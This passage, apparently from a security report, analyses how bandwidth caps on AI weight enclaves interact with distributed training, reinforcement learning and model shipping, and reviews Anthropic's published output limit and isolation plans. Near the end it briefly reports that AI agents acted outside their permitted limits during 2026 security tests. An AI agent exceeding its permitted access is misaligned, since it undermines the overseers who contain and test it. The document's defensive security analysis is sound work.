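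Carrying the drives would require a considerable security operation. If three outlying sites each sent 2 TB to a central site every day and received 2 TB back, couriers would transport 540 drives in 90 days, each large enough for the entire model. A thief who stole one drive and its key would not need to defeat the cap. RAND's stricter SL5 benchmark would rule this out if it treats such shipments like any other data leaving the isolated network. It allows 50 GB a month, and a single site sending 2 TB a day would send 1,200 times that much.

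The alternative is a fast encrypted line between the sites. The SL5 draft already allows such lines for the less sensitive parts of the company's isolated network. Each line needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance line against a state. They also want all enclave traffic leaving the protected area to run through hardened conduits with alarms, even when encrypted. A company could install these between neighbouring buildings, but it could hardly do so over hundreds of kilometres.

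A line fast enough to deliver 2 TB before the next training step would also defeat the purpose of the cap, because a thief who found a way around the encryption could take the same 2 TB just as quickly.

### Exchanging less data

Several training methods need far less communication, because their designers wanted to connect distant data centres or volunteers' machines. Most derive from DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for H steps before it contacts the others. All sites start with the same weights, θ. After H steps, site m has the weights θₘ, and it sends out the difference

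Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The sites calculate the average difference, Δ, and treat it as a gradient. In the simplest version, the new weights are θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the change. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo's rule also takes earlier changes into account.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but each exchange is still as large as the model. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, which avoids large bursts. Sites can also keep training while a fragment is in transit.

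In Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, each group of machines trains at its own speed and no longer waits for the others. The groups exchange fragments with a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. In their tests, the groups exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. For a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, this reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 3.3, or to 0.84 with 4-bit values. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes another variant for models above 100 billion parameters.

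Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed the exchanges much further. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with up to 20 participants at a time exchanging updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the largest 1 in 64 values of its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, or 0.22 bits per parameter. It kept the rest and added most of it to its next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression, relative to 32-bit values. The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, slightly above Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests.

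The table applies these methods to the running example. It counts only the data that one site sends.

| Method | Data per exchange | Steps between exchanges | Average per step | Steps a year under the SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 TB | 1 | 2 TB | 0.025 |
| DiLoCo, as tested by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 TB | 500 | 4 GB | 12 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 83 GB | 1 | 83 GB | 0.6 |
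| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 21 GB | 1 | 21 GB | 2.4 |
| Covenant-72B's method | 27 GB | 30 | 0.9 GB | 55 |

None of them comes close to fitting under the cap. Covenant-72B trained for at least 110,000 steps, which would take about 2,000 years at 55 steps a year. Combining its compression with DiLoCo's 500-step interval would reduce this to about 120 years, but the model might not learn properly, since Lidin and colleagues say that synchronising every 100 steps already hurts performance.

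A looser cap wouldn't solve the problem, because a thief could add up these updates, as he could parameter gradients, to get the finished weights. He would also need the starting weights, but those of a new model are random numbers, which a program can often regenerate from a short seed. Each participant in Covenant-72B kept its own full copy of the model up to date by adding up the others' updates. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, explains that participants stored their updates in cloud storage and posted the access credentials publicly. This suited a project that intended to publish its model, but a weight enclave is meant to prevent such access.

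But compression could make physical transport safer. A daily update of 27 GB would fit on a memory card too small to hold the whole model, or even the 100 GB that RAND's advice gives as the model's effective size. A thief who intercepted one card would get only a small part of what they needed. This would make the SL5 draft's suggestion of daily deliveries more practical, although no site in these experiments trained alone for close to a day's worth of ordinary steps.

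Decoupled DiLoCo may also be useful within a single enclave, where communication is unlimited but failures are common. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, dividing the cluster into eight independent groups raised the share of useful computing time from 88% to 98%, because a failure interrupted only one group. A group that has missed many steps can copy the current state from another group instead of loading an old checkpoint. The central program runs on ordinary processors, but it holds a full copy of the weights, so the developer would have to protect those machines as carefully as the accelerators. The developer also could not borrow spare accelerators at other locations for a few hours, which the method otherwise allows.

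### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also moves the weights repeatedly. After every update, or every few updates, the machines that train the model send new weights to the machines that generate its answers. If this happened every ten minutes with 8-bit weights, one group of generating machines would receive 144 TB a day, and 50 groups would receive 7,200 TB. The training and generating machines therefore belong in the same enclave, even though the answers sent back are small.

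Programming tasks create a harder problem, because scoring them requires running the code the model writes. Under the SL5 draft's rule on signed code, this has to happen outside the enclave. Suppose that each training step includes 10,000 attempts at a task, and the model writes 2,000 tokens of code and commands in each. At 17 bits per token, that is 42 MB per step. With a step every ten minutes, the total is 6 GB a day, while the SL4 limit is 137 MB. Compressing the text to 1.4 bits per token, as *Haiku to Opus* did for chatbot conversations, would reduce the total to about 500 MB a day, still almost four times the limit.

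The developer could raise the cap to 500 MB a day, but a thief could then move 100 GB out of the enclave in 200 days. This would be less serious under the SL5 draft, because the thief would still have to get the data out of the company's isolated network. The developer could instead run the model's code on separate machines inside the boundary that never hold weights. That would keep the cap low, but the developer would need an exception to the rule on signed code and would have to isolate those machines very carefully from the accelerators.

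Reinforcement learning across several sites might fit under a cap if the developer trained only a small adapter and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each site would need a copy of the full model at the start, but would then exchange only the adapter. If the adapter were 100 MB, one site sending a daily update would use 36.5 GB a year. Two sites sharing a cap of 50 GB a year could each send an update about every day and a half, leaving nothing for other output. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's study of bandwidth limits leaves both reinforcement learning and adapter training to future work, and it isn't clear how much a frontier model could learn through such a small adapter.

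### Sending the finished model to other sites

A developer that serves customers from several data centres has to send a copy of the model to each centre. The inference sites don't need the master copy or the optimizer state, so the developer can round the weights to 8 bits inside the training enclave and send 1 TB instead of 14. A thief who intercepted this file and its key could still run and fine-tune the model, but would find it harder to continue the original training.

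Even 1 TB is 20 years of output under the SL4 limit, so the copy has to travel on a drive. The SL5 draft sorts employees into five levels of vetting, and at least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must belong to the highest level. RAND's benchmark adds approval by a senior executive and a fixed number of copies. A careful transfer might then proceed as follows:

1. A signed program in the training enclave encrypts the weights with a new key and writes them to a numbered drive.
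2. Guards take the drive to the inference site, where two people check its number and seal.
3. The key service verifies the accelerators at the new site and releases the key to them.
4. The accelerators load the weights, and a program confirms that the copy is complete.
5. Two people destroy the drive and record that the site now has one copy.

The key should stay behind until the drive has arrived. If the drive disappears on the way, the developer can destroy the key and start again with a new one. A second courier could carry the key in protected hardware, which would rule out a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack on its transmission.

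Eight accelerators, each reading 10 GB per second, could load the whole terabyte copy in about 13 seconds. A developer that sent a new model to ten sites every month would ship 120 drives a year. The three outlying sites in the earlier example would exchange more drives than that with the central site in three weeks of training.

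## What AI companies say they have built

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It has described the limit several times since, so outsiders can see how its claims have changed, but they can't check most of them.

### Anthropic's output limit

Anthropic introduced the limit as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The policy's third level, ASL-3, is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was that capable, but applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

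Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic based many of them on the practice of other careful companies, but described the limit on outgoing bandwidth as more unusual and experimental, and called the first version of the limit "preliminary". Its argument for the limit, like RAND's, relied on the size of the weights.

Anthropic said in its announcement that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and its security systems can then block the traffic. It expected to lower its bandwidth limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. This goal is less ambitious than that of RAND's example caps, under which copying the full weights would take years even if nobody noticed.

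Anthropic gave two other reasons for the limit. To set it, the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to an air-gapped network, and the limit was a step toward that.

Another of the new controls requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Under RAND's stricter SL3 benchmark, nobody has direct read access, even with permission. Anthropic doesn't say whether approved employees can read the weight files or only use systems that contain them.

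It is also unclear whether the limit applies to every copy of the weights. Anthropic sells access to Claude both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires these partners to have equivalent security and gives examples, including code review by several people, audit logs and penetration testing (simulated attacks by hired experts). The examples don't include an output limit, but the list may be incomplete.

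### The attackers it excludes

The table compares the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop with the nearest levels on RAND's scale. The match is approximate because the two schemes sort attackers differently.

| Attacker | Within the scope of ASL-3? | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and criminal groups | Yes | SL2 or SL3 |
| State groups using broad, untargeted attacks | Yes | SL2 or SL3 |
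| Corporate spies | Yes | SL3 |
| Employee without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | SL3 |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| State operation aimed at Anthropic, or one of about ten private groups with similar resources | No | SL4 or SL5 |

Anthropic calls the second kind of employee a "sophisticated" insider, but its definition depends only on access. The standard doesn't cover a resentful engineer with no special skill in espionage if he can request access to the right systems, nor does it cover the 50 employees in Nevo's example, who could all read the weights. The output limit and the second person's approval might still stop one of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would.

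Anthropic's explanation for excluding states has changed. In its 2025 policy, it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase states' ability to do harm. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote instead that defending against state attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The newer explanation is more worrying, because the model may now be worth a state's effort. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos, its next generation of models, as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

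### What the 2026 documents add

The February risk report lists the output limit first among ten notable security controls. Anthropic describes it as a network-level restriction that makes stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic no longer calls the limit preliminary, but gives no figure for it, either in bits per second or as a share of the weights, and reports no test results.

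Almost any limit would fit that description, whether it delayed a thief by hours or by decades. To judge the protection, an outsider would also need to know whether the limit covers all sites combined, whether software or hardware enforces it, and how quickly Anthropic would notice a theft. For example, if 100 GB were enough for a usable copy and Anthropic needed up to 30 days to notice, the combined limit would have to be below about 310,000 bits per second.

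Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. The output limit is still one of ten listed controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the security weblog rud.is. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the controls from the public version without identifying the six, so readers can't tell whether the output limit has a known weakness. In 2025, the company said its next steps included reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them, but it didn't say whether the output limit had any.

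Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief who knows what transfer rate sets off an alarm can stay just below it. But a hard cap remains almost as effective when its value is public, because the thief can't exceed it. Anthropic could also let an independent auditor check the figure and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

The August report also gives reasons to expect more attempts at theft, according to rud.is. Anthropic is using computers from more providers, some with less mature security than others. Its measures against distillation and its stricter checks on customers also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. This side effect of restricting the interface is a good reason to strengthen the enclave at the same time.

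Anthropic says it uses the output limit but doesn't promise to keep it. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required specific controls, an approach Anthropic later found "overly rigid". The third version keeps the general aim of being well protected against most thieves. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says that protection for its most powerful models will be at least as rigorous as it was in February 2026, although the methods may change. The policy describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments". A separate document covers weight protection under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and Anthropic distinguishes that document from the scaling policy, which remains voluntary.

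### Plans for isolated work

In February 2026, Anthropic considered a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through APIs instead of raw weights. This is the closest its published plans come to making a narrow interface the only path to the weights. The proposal suggests that some employees still worked with raw weights at the time. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, lists the pilot among several candidates, but by April the company had chosen two other projects.

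The table shows how far Anthropic says it has got with these and related measures.

| Measure | Status | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing bandwidth | In use | August 2026 |
| Blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default | In use | August 2026 |
| Checking that answers come from a particular set of weights | Prototype running on the live service | October 2026 |
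| Air-gapped research and engineering | Prototype without matching physical security | October 2026 |
| Inference in isolated environments | Planned for the "near future" | October 2026 |
| All work with models through APIs | Candidate, not chosen in April | February 2026 |
| Confidential computing for all research and development | Candidate for a feasibility study, not chosen in April | February 2026 |

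One of the chosen projects was a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections. Anthropic wanted to learn which parts it would need and how much productivity it would lose. In May, it postponed the first results from mid-May to the end of September to focus on more immediate security work. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. The SL5 Task Force, by contrast, hopes to make such a change possible within months.

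By October, Anthropic considered the substantive parts of the project broadly complete. It had run workloads in prototype environments to test how much productivity would be lost, and had begun to add some of the necessary controls to its real systems. But it had done little on physical security, and its public update doesn't include the measured loss in productivity, which would be valuable because earlier warnings about such losses were only qualitative.

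The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect attackers who secretly alter or replace a model. The company now also signs all the text its models exchange internally, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. A signature can show that nobody changed an answer after it was signed, but tampered software could still hide stolen data in the answer before signing it. To prevent that, the check would have to recompute the choice of each token, as in the work by Karvonen, Rinberg and others. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether its prototype does this.

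Confidential computing also seems to be at an early stage. When Anthropic published its design with Pattern Labs, it called the work a sketch of its research and said it was too soon to predict which features would follow.

### Outbound traffic after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's response. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the three incidents it reported in July, because they happened in another organisation's test environment.

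The post also describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Most of this happened before July, so it would be wrong to describe these controls as a response to the incidents.

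Blocking traffic by default limits where data can go, but not how much can leave. A cluster allowed to contact only one approved storage service could still send the whole model there, and a thief who controlled an account at that service could then download it. Blocking does make a cap on data transfer easier to enforce, because the company has fewer connections to measure.

Anthropic now recommends a similar arrangement for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model's API. The weights stay with Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the restriction applies to the computers where the agent uses its tools. Testers should check that the environment is closed before every evaluation.

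Anthropic admits that its testing had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and its reviews found several configuration mistakes. A misconfigured network device could cause an output limit to fail in the same way. Anthropic's February report describes automatic tests that confirm two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. The company could test its output limit similarly, by regularly trying to send out more dummy data than the limit allows.

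### Outside checks and estimates

Anthropic's claims about its output limit have little public confirmation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined its early design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certificates, some of which required audits, and hires experts to attack its systems. This is evidence of a serious security programme, but the company hasn't published the auditors' findings, and a general certificate doesn't show how long it would take to copy a terabyte of weights.

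Outside reviews of the risk reports haven't filled this gap. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, examines the part of the February report about automating AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but didn't, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in thezvi's newsletter.

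The most specific estimate for the industry as a whole comes from a May 2025 talk, *Security*, by Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and works with people from across the industry. She estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company had stated it publicly. She didn't name the companies at each level or list their controls.

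Thiergart also said that some developers' weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't allow. An output cap on a data centre wouldn't protect weights on a stolen laptop.

In its August 2026 report, according to rud.is, Anthropic judged that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. This judgement isn't on RAND's scale, but if it is right, probably no company has fully reached SL4. Anthropic knows its own systems well but presumably knows less about its competitors', and the comparison also makes its own shortcomings look more normal.

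Neither estimate shows how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI individually protect their weights. Each company has its own networks, suppliers and rules for staff, so Anthropic's use of an output limit doesn't indicate whether the others have one.
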